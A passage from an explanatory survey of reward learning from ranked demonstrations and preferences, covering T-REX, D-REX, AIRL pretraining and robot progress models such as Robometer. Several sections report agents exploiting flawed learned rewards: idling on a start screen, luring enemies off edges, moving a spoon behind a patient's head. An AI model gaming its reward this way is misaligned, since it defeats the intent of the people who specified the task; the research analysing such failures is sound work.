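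Novoseller and colleagues extended the approach and tested it on chopping trees in Minecraft, with 25 demonstrations. They used no human comparisons, so the reward model learned only from automatic labels. They describe the result as competitive with alternatives including behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning on the true reward. Unlike the Atari protocol, theirs keeps adding new clips of the agent throughout training and always labels them as worse than the demonstrations. This is reasonable for a task that people do well, but it would penalise an agent for outperforming its demonstrators.

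*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises methods that use demonstrations and preferences in separate stages. Brown and colleagues instead fit one reward model to both at once.

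## Ranking the demonstrations themselves

The Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues needed someone to answer questions throughout training. If the demonstrations differ in quality, a person can instead rank them once, before training starts. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* introduced one such method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which aims to train an agent that does better than every demonstration it learned from, even when all of them are poor.

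### From twelve games to thousands of comparisons

T-REX works like this:

1. Someone puts the demonstrations in order from worst to best. They can compare pairs or give each demonstration a mark, since the program uses only the order.
2. The program picks two demonstrations at random and cuts a snippet of the same length from each. In most of the Atari experiments, a snippet has 50 to 100 observations.
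3. It labels the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one. It repeats this until it has 6,000 labelled pairs.
4. It fits a neural network to these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the network's scores, while the reward model stays fixed.

The network scores only what the agent observes, so the demonstrations don't have to include the expert's actions.

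A ranking of $n$ demonstrations contains $n(n-1)/2$ ordered pairs, so 12 demonstrations give 66 pairs. A person who uses binary search to place each demonstration in the ranking needs at most 33 comparisons to produce all 66. Cutting the demonstrations into snippets gives many more pairs. A trajectory of 1,000 steps contains 951 different snippets of 50 steps, so two such trajectories give about 900,000 pairs with one snippet from each, and 12 give about 60 million.

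Most of these pairs add little information, because a reward model that orders the 11 neighbouring pairs correctly also orders all 66 correctly. Snippets add information only to the extent that the parts of a better demonstration are also better. This is often false for a particular pair, because a good game can contain a dull stretch. T-REX relies on such errors averaging out, but they didn't in Enduro. An agent trained with short snippets scored no points, and the researchers had to use nearly complete games with most of the frames removed.

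### Why a ranking can lead past the best demonstration

Suppose a robot should walk as far as possible and can walk any whole number of metres from 1 to 10. Its three demonstrations cover 1, 2 and 3 metres. If the reward were one point per metre and β = 1, IRL's formula for noisy experts would give the 3-metre walk a probability of only 0.06%, since such an expert would nearly always walk much further. A reward of zero everywhere would give each walk a probability of 10%, so IRL rejects the true reward. Lowering β doesn't help, because all three walks are shorter than the average possible walk.

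A ranking that puts a 3-metre walk above a 2-metre walk, and a 2-metre walk above a 1-metre walk, rules out a reward that is zero everywhere. The ranking fits a reward of one point per metre, and a policy trained on that reward will walk 10 metres, but it also fits a reward that rises up to 3 metres and falls afterwards. The demonstrations contain no evidence about longer walks, so T-REX does better than the demonstrator only if the network's learned reward keeps rising beyond 3 metres.

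Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, give a condition that guarantees an improvement. Write $J^*$ for the best achievable expected return (total discounted reward) and $J_D$ for the average return of the demonstrations. The learned policy beats that average if

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

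Here $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the learned policy's behaviour is from optimal behaviour, $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 per step adds 2 to the right-hand side. Poor demonstrators are easier to beat because they make the left-hand side larger. However, nobody can check the condition without knowing the true reward.

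They also prove that a complete ranking of all policies narrows down the possible rewards at least as much as knowing the best policy does. If each comparison removes half of the remaining wrong rewards, seven comparisons remove 99% of them. Real comparisons overlap far more, as the 66 pairs above illustrate, so the result explains why rankings help but doesn't predict how many comparisons a person has to give.

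### What T-REX scored

In the main experiments, the demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent at various stages of its training, and the program ranked them by their true reward, so these experiments used no human demonstrators or rankers.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the best of nine demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5. The T-REX policy covered 46.9, and an agent trained on the true reward covered 199. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, T-REX raised the distance from 3.7 to 15.1, close to the 15.9 reached by the agent trained on the true reward. T-REX failed on the four-legged Ant, where the best of 40 demonstrations covered 54.6 and the T-REX policy covered only 7.3.

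For Atari, the researchers used 12 demonstrations per game. They repeated the experiment with rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who watched pairs of demonstrations and voted for the better one. Each pair received six votes, and the researchers dropped pairs without a clear winner. Each T-REX score is an average over 30 plays of a game for the best of three training runs.

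| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers' ranking | Workers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

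T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games with the true ranking, and in five with the workers' ranking. GAIL, the IRL method based on a classifier, didn't beat the best demonstration in any game, although it learned from better data. T-REX scored higher than the combined method of Ibarz and colleagues in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, with far weaker demonstrations and no questions during training. It scored lower in the other four games that both tested. The comparison is biased towards T-REX, because Ibarz and colleagues averaged their three runs instead of reporting the best.

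The Q\*bert score is poor evidence that T-REX inferred the goal. The learned reward matched the true reward poorly, and the agent scored by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge, a tactic that no demonstration had shown.

Demonstrations by novice human players, again ranked by true score, gave mixed results. T-REX beat the best novice in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. In Montezuma's Revenge it scored nothing, while the best novice scored 2,600 points, and in Ms Pacman it scored less than half as much as the best novice. Both are maze games with several goals to balance, as is Hero. T-REX therefore fails in some of the games where Ibarz and colleagues found demonstrations most useful. Their agent could copy the expert's route through the maze, but a T-REX agent has to find the route using only the learned reward.

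T-REX can also work without anyone ranking the demonstrations if the demonstrator is still learning. Ranking later demonstrations above earlier ones gave results on the robots that were mostly comparable with those from the true ranking. This would suit recordings of a person practising a task, although the experiment used demonstrations only from a learning program.

### Replacing the ranker with noise

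Brown, Goo and Niekum also removed the need for demonstrations of different quality. Their method, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), generates worse trajectories itself. It trains a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning, then runs that policy in the environment and, with probability ε at each step, replaces the policy's action with a random one. D-REX assumes that a higher ε means worse behaviour, so it ranks the trajectories by ε and passes them to T-REX.

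For Atari, the program uses five noise levels between 0.02 and 1, with 20 trajectories for each. Trajectories from the same level count as equally good, so only pairs from different levels are ranked, which gives 4,000 ordered pairs without any human judgment. Anything that becomes rarer as the noise increases, such as hitting the ball, is probably good, and anything equally common at every level is probably irrelevant.

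Brown, Goo and Niekum support the assumption with a simplified proof. If the clone picks the right action with probability $p$ and there are many possible actions, the expected share of wrong actions at noise level $\varepsilon$ is $1 - p(1-\varepsilon)$. With $p = 0.6$, this share rises from 40% without noise to 70% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 100% at $\varepsilon = 1$. The proof assumes that states are independent and that each has exactly one right action, and it counts mistakes rather than lost reward. In their experiments, average performance did fall almost steadily as they added noise.

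The assumption fails if the clone is hardly better than random, because adding noise then barely worsens its performance. It can also fail if the clone gets stuck. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to release a new ball, and a clone without noise may never press it, so a little noise improves its play. This is why the lowest noise level for Atari is above zero. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) raises the more general objection that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains.

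Adding noise also can't show which of the demonstrator's habits are mistakes. If a driver always brakes too early, random actions make early braking rarer, so D-REX will tend to reward it. A person ranking several drives could penalize that habit.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It used one demonstration for each of two robots and ten for each of seven Atari games. The demonstrators were again half-trained agents, and the scores are again the best of three runs. GAIL scored higher than D-REX on Hopper. In Pong, D-REX lost by 9.5 points on average, although the cloned policy it started from won by 8.6.

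### A bonus for staying alive

Better players usually survive longer, so a reward model could fit many rankings just by rewarding elapsed time. Both methods encourage this. For Atari, they squash the network's scores into the range from 0 to 1 before training the policy, so every additional step earns a positive reward. They also never let the snippet from the better trajectory start earlier than the one from the worse trajectory. This prevents unfair comparisons between early and late parts of a game, but it also leads the model to associate late screens with higher reward.

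To test for this shortcut, Brown, Goo and Niekum trained an agent that received one point per step and no other reward.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

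D-REX beat the survival agent in every game except Pong, so it usually learned more than a bonus for survival. This is clearest in Enduro and Seaquest, because an agent can prolong those games by doing nothing. But the survival agent, which learned nothing from demonstrations, beat the best demonstration in three of the seven games, so beating a weak demonstrator at Atari is less impressive than it sounds. The survival agent also scored 5,584 points in Beam Rider, more than T-REX did, which may explain why T-REX did so well with a ranking that was wrong for 37% of pairs.

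The shortcut appeared in practice. The T-REX paper reports that in Pong, the reward model learned to give higher reward to long games that nobody clearly won or lost. With D-REX, some agents stayed at the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. The researchers fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. This works, but it depends on someone knowing which shortcut to rule out.

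### Rewards that rank well and train badly

Using elapsed time is one example of causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that only accompanies the true cause. Tien, He and colleagues studied it in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They made trajectories by adding noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX does, but labelled them by the true reward. Their largest training set had 52,326 comparisons, covering every pair of 324 trajectories.

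| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward. The failures therefore came from the reward model, since the reinforcement learning algorithm had found behaviour that the model rated highly.

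In the feeding task, nearly all trajectories approach the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which in the training data is almost the same as favouring a spoon closer to the mouth. But the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed was weakly correlated with success, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin.

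The T-REX paper argued that many ranked pairs protect against overfitting, but these results show a limit to that protection. New comparisons drawn from the same kind of trajectories contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a reward model that relies on those correlations can still score well on them. Training a policy then drives the agent into states where the correlations no longer hold. Accuracy on held-out rankings is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward is safe to optimise. Tien and colleagues found models with 99.5% accuracy that produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

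Three things made the problem worse. Irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of each joint in the reaching task, gave the model more coincidental patterns to learn. Label errors made the policies worse, though test accuracy stayed high. But T-REX had tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs on Hopper, so tolerance to noise seems to depend on the task. Missing inputs did the most visible damage. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. An agent trained on the true reward with the same inputs missing succeeded 99% of the time.

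### Remedies and newer methods

Removing inputs known to be irrelevant generally helped, but not in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which the model needs. Adding a more meaningful input can also help. The scratching robot improved drastically once the reward model received a signal for whether a scratch had succeeded, which it had failed to infer from positions and forces. Larger networks did not reliably help. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the agent for leaving the states in the training data, but performance got even worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too.

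They suggest asking people further questions as the policy learns, so that someone sees the robot reach behind the patient's head and gives that behavior a low rating. This is probably the most direct remedy, but it brings back the live queries that ranking the demonstrations was meant to avoid.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) ask all preference questions before policy training. They built six grid tasks with deliberate spurious correlations. In some of these tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. The agent in the stored trajectories walks to the goal and stops, so still water is correlated with success. A reward model that relies on this correlation will reward the agent for stopping anywhere.

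Their method, IMPEC, builds a complete ranking of stored trajectories. It picks the trajectory whose place in the ranking should reveal most about the reward, asks for a few comparisons to find that place, and derives labels against every trajectory already in the list. In a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning with the same number of comparisons, mainly because fewer runs learned the planted coincidence. Choosing individual pairs by information gain was often no better than ordinary preference learning, which suggests that the complete ranking matters. But each result comes from five runs, and Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong". IMPEC may also be sensitive to wrong answers, since a single one can misplace a trajectory and produce many false labels.

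Another weakness of T-REX is that a label for a whole segment doesn't show which steps made it better. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that rewards fitted to such labels are nearly constant within each segment. Its method, SPW, gives more weight to the steps of a labelled segment that most resemble a step in a single expert demonstration, then fits the reward to the weighted sums. With 200 comparisons of mixed-quality segments, SPW had a 75% success rate on a robot sweeping task, compared with 23% for the standard method. SPW had the highest success rate on six of eight tasks, and a method that turns preferences into ranked lists did better on the other two.

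Brown, Ek and Mullins also use ranked demonstrations but, unlike T-REX, rank them against the agent's own behaviour as well. *Imitating the Imperfect* uses no rankings and instead infers from the data how skilled the demonstrators were. It also criticises T-REX and D-REX for keeping the reward fixed while the policy trains.

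## Pretraining a neural reward model on demonstrations

T-REX needs demonstrations of different quality and a way to rank them, but IRL can fit a neural reward model to unranked demonstrations. The same network can then be fine-tuned, or trained further, on a person's comparisons. Brown and colleagues call this two-stage recipe the standard way to combine the two kinds of feedback, and cite the Atari work and both DemPref papers as examples. But the Atari protocol mainly pretrained the policy, and DemPref's rewards had only three or four weights. There is much less evidence for training one neural reward model in both stages.

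### What the network learns to separate

Many current methods build on maximum-entropy IRL, which uses the demonstration formula from earlier. It is called "maximum-entropy" because this formula assumes as little as possible beyond what the evidence shows.

Instead of a belief over all possible weights, as in DemPref, the program keeps a single network and repeatedly adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make the demonstrations more probable. With β = 1, it moves them in the direction

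$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\tau_D) = \nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau_D) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The first term raises the network's score for the demonstration $\tau_D$. The subtracted term, which comes from the denominator that DemPref leaves out, lowers the scores of trajectories that are likely under the current reward. There are too many of these trajectories to list, so the program trains a policy on the current reward and samples trajectories from it. The network therefore learns to score the expert's behaviour above that of a policy trained on the network's own scores. Once the policy behaves like the expert, the two terms cancel on average and the weights converge.

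Adversarial IRL (AIRL) turns this into a classification problem. A network called the discriminator receives states and actions from the demonstrations and from the latest policy, and estimates the probability $D$ that each came from the expert. As in GAIL, the policy earns reward for fooling it. AIRL builds the discriminator around a score $f$:

$$D(s, a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

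where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose that in some state the expert turns left 80% of the time and right 20% of the time, while the policy does each half the time. If both reach this state equally often, the best possible discriminator gives a left turn a 62% chance of being the expert's and a right turn 29%. To produce these numbers, $f$ has to be −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right, which are the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.2.

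Both methods produce a network that scores every step. The totals of these scores over each clip can be used in the Bradley-Terry formula, so training can move directly to comparisons.

The pretrained network may not be the right one, because many reward functions explain the same demonstrations. Suppose one reward function gives a robot 10 points for reaching a goal, and another also adds 1 point for each step towards the goal and subtracts 1 for each step back. The robot gets the same net bonus on every route from the start to the goal, so if all possible trajectories end at the goal, the formula gives the demonstrations exactly the same probability under both reward functions. Comparisons of short clips can distinguish the two, since a clip may show only a step forwards or only a step back. The demonstrations also provide little information about places that neither the expert nor the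 policy visits, so the network's scores there can be almost anything.

### What can break at the handover

One problem is that the scores from the first stage can be on the wrong scale for comparisons. If the network scores one clip 20 points higher than another, Bradley-Terry predicts with near certainty that a person will prefer the higher-scoring clip. If the person picks the other one, the program needs many updates to close the gap, and each update can also change the scores of unrelated clips. If the gap is only 0.01, the prediction is 50.2%, and a few answers can overwrite what the network learned from the demonstrations. IRL won't necessarily arrive at the right scale, because a person's β for demonstrating can differ from their β for judging. Ibarz and colleagues rescale their reward model's scores to keep the policy's training stable, but this doesn't determine how confident the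 model's predictions about comparisons should be. A simple remedy would be to divide all the scores by a constant, chosen so that the predictions fit the first batch of answers.

A discriminator can also transfer very little to the reward model. In GAIL, the discriminator has no separate score $f$. A common choice of reward is $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, which in the example is 0.47 for left and −0.92 for right. Once the policy has learned to turn left 80% of the time, the discriminator can no longer distinguish it from the expert, and both rewards are 0. These rewards only indicate how the current policy should change, whereas people compare clips by how good they are, regardless of which policy produced them.

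AIRL's $f$ avoids this, at least in theory. Once the policy matches the expert, $f$ still scores left 1.39 points higher than right, so it is the better part to keep. But the discriminator trains on the latest policy's behaviour, which contains few beginner's mistakes by the end. The scores $f$ gives those mistakes can then drift, and a new policy trained on $f$ from scratch would begin by making them.

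Brown and colleagues warn that the network may forget what only the demonstrations showed, or never learn it. Suppose the expert always walks around a rug, and none of the clips people later compare come near it. The fine-tuning loss measures only how well the network predicts people's answers, so the network can stop giving the rug a low score without any penalty. Strong regularisation makes this more likely by pulling the weights towards simpler solutions. The network may also never have learned to give the rug a low score, if the first-stage policy didn't explore enough to step on it.

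The last problem is knowing when to stop the first stage. If the number of possible trajectories is finite, the exact loss, $-\log P(\tau_D)$, can't fall below 0, because no probability exceeds 1. But computing it requires the denominator, so programs commonly minimise a substitute: the average score of the policy's trajectories minus the average score of the demonstrations. If these averages are 1 and 2, the loss is −1. Multiplying every score by 100 lowers the loss to −100, although the network ranks all trajectories exactly as before. The loss can therefore keep falling without the network learning anything, and the scale of the scores grows along with it. (DemPref avoids this by limiting the length of its weight vectors.)

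Since this loss has no lower bound, Brown and colleagues couldn't train until it levelled off. Instead, they tested the two-stage recipe with several fixed numbers of passes through the data and reported the best result. The recipe still performed worse than LEOPARD, their method for learning from both kinds of feedback at once. They could choose the best number of passes because their tasks had a true reward to check against, which a real application wouldn't have.

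### From 1,400 comparisons to 10, in one case out of four

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested this approach with AIRL. Batrineanu (2024), in *Exploring the Synergy between Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, studied how far IRL can reduce the number of comparisons needed. AIRL first learned a reward and a policy from demonstrations, and both were then used to initialize preference learning. Programs supplied all the demonstrations and preference labels, and the pairs to compare were chosen at random.

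The thesis used two small standard tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and can score up to 500 points. In Pendulum, it swings a pendulum up and holds it there. Pendulum scores are negative, and scores closer to 0 are better. Batrineanu trained agents without demonstrations on 250, 800 and 1,400 comparisons, and used the 1,400-comparison agent as the baseline because it did best on both tasks. The noisy demonstrations came from an expert whose actions were sometimes replaced by random ones. Each score below is an average over five runs.

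| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | None | 1,400 | 208 |
| CartPole | 20 perfect | 10 | 425 |
| CartPole | 60 perfect | 10 | 396 |
| CartPole | 1,400 noisy | 1,400 | 108 |
| Pendulum | None | 1,400 | −318 |
| Pendulum | 1,400 perfect | 1,400 | −558 |
| Pendulum | 1,400 noisy | 1,200 | −332 |

With perfect demonstrations in CartPole, 10 comparisons were enough to beat the baseline. The thesis reports this as a reduction of about 93%, but a drop from 1,400 to 10 is 99%. It found no reduction in the other three settings.

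Even the successful case is weaker evidence than it looks. AIRL had already reached almost 500 points before the first comparison, so comparisons could hardly improve the score, and the final agents scored lower than that. Twenty perfect demonstrations made comparisons unnecessary on an easy task, but this doesn't show that they made each comparison more useful. The baseline was also poor. The thesis counts CartPole as solved at 195 points, a threshold from a version of the task that lasts only 200 steps. Because the second stage started with the policy as well as the reward model from the first, the experiment can't show how much the pretrained reward model contributed.

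Noisy demonstrations were very damaging in CartPole. Batrineanu reports seven combinations of noisy demonstrations and comparisons, with scores between 11 and 108. The best used as many comparisons as the baseline but scored about half as much, so the demonstrations had made performance worse.

In Pendulum, the noisy demonstrations did better than the perfect ones. The thesis suggests that they showed the agent a wider variety of states, while the perfect ones led to overfitting and too little exploration. But the 95% confidence intervals for the Pendulum scores in the table range from about ±280 to ±400, which is too wide to establish any of these differences. They are also too wide to rule out a small saving, since the agent with 1,200 comparisons scored almost the same as the baseline. (The baseline itself is uncertain, because the text of the thesis gives its score as −131.8.)

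*Decreasing the number of demonstrations required for Inverse Reinforcement Learning by integrating human feedback* (Ogurlu, 2024), which had the same supervisors, is about the reverse question of whether comparisons can reduce the number of demonstrations required. In CartPole, two perfect demonstrations were enough for AIRL alone. It did noticeably worse with demonstrations from an expert that averaged 474 points, especially with 20 of them instead of 60. To try to fix this, Ogurlu fine-tuned the reward model from 20 demonstrations on 100 comparisons and the one from 60 demonstrations on 300, then trained a policy on each fine-tuned model. These policies earned only about 160 points per episode, and the reward from AIRL alone worked better.

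This test evaluates the reward model more directly than Batrineanu's, because its last step trains a policy on the finished reward. Ogurlu suspects that the reward from the first stage was wrong and misled the second stage, but says the cause is unknown. The handover problems suggest other explanations. AIRL had already trained the policy that produced the first clips for comparison, so those clips may have contained few of the falls a new policy starts with. The reward's scale may also have been wrong, and neither thesis describes adjusting it between the stages. Two student projects on toy tasks are too little evidence to settle whether the recipe works, but they show that fine-tuning on correct answers can make a pretrained reward model worse.

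### Other head starts that failed in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues tried several other ways to give a reward model a head start, without success. Training became unstable when they copied weights from the policy to the reward model, and also when they let the two networks share some weights. Either method might have helped, because both networks process the same screens and each otherwise has to learn from scratch to recognise what is on them. Sharing weights probably destabilised training because every update to the policy also changed the reward that the policy was learning to maximise.

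They also built the reward model on layers from a network trained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. This slightly reduced the number of labels needed in a few games. They also tried a semi-supervised method, which learns from a few labelled screens and many unlabelled ones, but it brought little improvement and made training less stable. The researchers couldn't tell whether the method was unsuited to Atari graphics or whether the problem was reward learning itself, where two screens that look almost the same can have very different rewards.

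Finally, they had the annotator compare pairs of clips that both came from demonstrations, so that the reward model would learn about more of the game. This didn't affect performance. T-REX learns a lot from comparing demonstrations with each other, but its demonstrations ranged from very poor to fairly good. In this experiment, a single game tester recorded all the demonstrations, and in a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where every demonstration scored between 32,300 and 34,900 points, there was little difference in quality to learn from.

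These failures are only weak evidence against pretraining on demonstrations. Photographs and unlabelled screens contain no information about what the expert was trying to achieve, and the pairs of demonstration clips still needed an annotator.

### Predicting progress from robot videos

Recent work in robotics uses far more demonstrations and a simpler training target than IRL. The reward model watches a video of a robot, reads an instruction such as "put the marker in the pen holder", and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed. In a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is

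$$p_t = \frac{t}{T},$$

so the target for frame 30 of 120 is 0.25. Training on this target requires no policy, so there is no discriminator to run out of signal. The scores have a fixed scale from 0 to 1, and the loss has a lower bound.

The method assumes that each frame of a demonstration brings the robot closer to finishing by the same amount. This is false if the operator pauses, or forgets to stop recording when the task is done. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) examined ten trajectories from each of their data sources to find where the task ended. A more serious problem is that successful demonstrations never show a robot losing progress, so a network could predict progress in them quite well just by recognising how late in the task a frame usually comes.

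*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) creates the missing examples by playing part of a demonstration forwards and then backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work and the target falls accordingly. From a small set of demonstrations, the method learns a reward model that takes instructions in words. It then scores the stored data with this model, pretrains a policy on those scores, and lets the robot practise a new variation of the task without new demonstrations. The reward model did up to 2.4 times as well as earlier ones on measures of generalisation. With its rewards, robots in simulation learned new tasks twice as well as with competing methods, and a real two-armed robot's performance improved fivefold.

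*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger collection, Open X-Embodiment, which contains about a million real-robot demonstrations from many laboratories. It adds recordings from RoboArena, a project that evaluates robot policies. Most of the demonstrations are successes, so the researchers turn some into failures by changing a video's instruction to one the robot didn't carry out, or by cutting the video off before the end. The resulting training set has 45,000 episodes, each scored as a whole from 1 to 5. People checked the 2,831 episodes in the test set.

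They chose progress scores after an experiment on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on learned progress scores did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, while policies trained on learned judgments of success or failure did much worse. Continuous scores and five-level scores worked about equally well, and people find five levels easier to apply consistently.

In the same experiment, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Lee and colleagues compared models at very different stages of training, including one they hadn't trained on the task at all. Accuracy can distinguish a bad reward model from a decent one and still be a poor guide to which of two very accurate models is safer to optimise. The result is therefore compatible with Tien and colleagues' finding that the more accurate of two reward models could train the worse policy.

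RoboReward's two models have 4 and 8 billion weights. Both are vision-language models, which are large networks that companies have already trained on images and text. In the researchers' own test of 22 models, they came first and fourth, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. On a real robot, rewards from the 8-billion-weight model produced better policies than rewards from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but worse policies than rewards from people.

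### Adding comparisons to progress

Failed attempts are common in robot data, but it is hard to say how much progress each frame of a failure represents. Liang and colleagues get around this by using comparisons. Their training set has over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people, and includes many failures without progress scores. The model, Robometer, starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion weights and learns to predict progress, recognise success, and identify which of two videos shows the instruction carried out better.

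Nobody answers these comparisons. They are automatic labels of three kinds:

- A successful demonstration beats a failed attempt at the same task, and a trajectory with a higher progress score beats one with a lower score.
- A video of the requested task beats a video of a different task.
- A video playing forwards beats the same video rewound.

The model receives eight frames from every trajectory, however long it is, so it can't use length as a sign of quality. This removes one of the shortcuts that T-REX and D-REX encouraged.

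Robometer compares two videos using a separate part of the network that takes both as input, rather than applying Bradley-Terry to the difference between their progress scores. The comparisons therefore don't require the progress scores to have any particular scale, and they can improve those scores only by changing the parts of the network that both tasks share.

Liang and colleagues trained the model with and without the comparisons to see how much they help. They tested each version on unfamiliar tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and on 976 new videos from three institutions. Three of the six kinds of robot or hand in those videos weren't in the training data. The table shows how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. The measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect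 and 0 is no better than chance.

| Training | LIBERO | New videos |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, successes only | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failures | 0.92 | 0.64 |

The middle row shows the effect of comparisons most clearly, because those models were trained on the same demonstrations as the models trained on progress alone. The gain in the last row comes partly from new data, which in the LIBERO experiment was 1,929 failed attempts added to 1,709 successful ones.

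On the new videos, all three versions predicted rising progress in successful attempts about equally well, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.95. A model can therefore perform very well on demonstrations but poorly on failures, which a reward model has to evaluate constantly once a policy starts to explore.

The vision-language model made a bigger difference than the comparisons. When the researchers replaced it with a version of ReWiND's network enlarged to 500 million weights, τ on the new videos fell from 0.64 to 0.01. Image features from another network had hardly helped in Atari games, but that network was small and trained on photographs that look nothing like the games. The Robometer test also changed the size of the network, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier training on images and text.

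### Results on new tasks

Liang and colleagues used Robometer without further training to improve π0, a general-purpose robot policy, on a real arm. On a one-stage task, π0's success rate rose from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less with Robometer, and to 55% with the smaller RoboReward model. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. People only had to put the objects back between attempts, because the reward model also detected when an attempt had succeeded. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

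Each figure comes from 20 test attempts. Some of the difference in the first task, 17 successes against 11, could be luck, but the difference in the second, 14 against 4, is harder to explain by luck. The researchers also used RoboReward to reward and end attempts while they were still in progress, although its developers designed it to score complete episodes.

Another experiment tests whether a pretrained reward model is a better starting point for further training. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both Robometer and the original vision-language model on about 11,000 successful and failed robot trajectories. After fine-tuning, the original model reached a τ of 0.10, while Robometer rose from 0.44 to 0.80. Both networks had the same design and saw the same new data, so the difference comes from Robometer's earlier training as a reward model. That training included failures and comparisons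 as well as demonstrations, so the result doesn't show how much demonstrations alone contributed.

Robometer can't measure contact forces or tell how firmly a gripper is holding an object until the result becomes visible, and it may miss rare kinds of failure or important events early in a long task. Its automatic labels mostly record whether the robot did what the instruction asked. If two robots both fold a towel correctly, one gently and one roughly, the labels don't show which the owner would prefer. The owner would still have to say which they prefer, and the Robometer experiments don't measure how many such questions the pretraining would save.

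## Training on both forms at the same time

Handover problems arise because the reward model learns from one kind of feedback first and the other afterwards. A joint method uses both throughout, by minimising a loss with a term for each:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{dem}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{pref}}(\theta).$$

The first term is low when the network fits the demonstrations, and the second is low when it predicts people's answers. The weight α sets how much the answers count. Fitting the demonstrations less well raises the loss throughout training, and comparisons can help from the start. But this only works if the same scores can make both terms small, and in the most obvious combination they can't.

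### Adding preferences to a discriminator

In *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences*, Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues (2023) explain that simply training a discriminator's scores on comparisons as well as demonstrations works badly, because those scores depend on the current policy and a person's preferences don't.

The expert in the earlier example turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, and a person might prefer a clip of a left turn to one of a right turn. While the policy turns each way half the time, the discriminator scores left at 0.47 and right at −0.92, which matches that preference. Once the policy matches the expert, the demonstration loss pushes both scores to 0, while the preference loss keeps pushing them apart. If the policy turns left 90% of the time, the demonstration loss pushes the scores towards −0.12 for left and 0.69 for right, which reverses the person's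 ranking.

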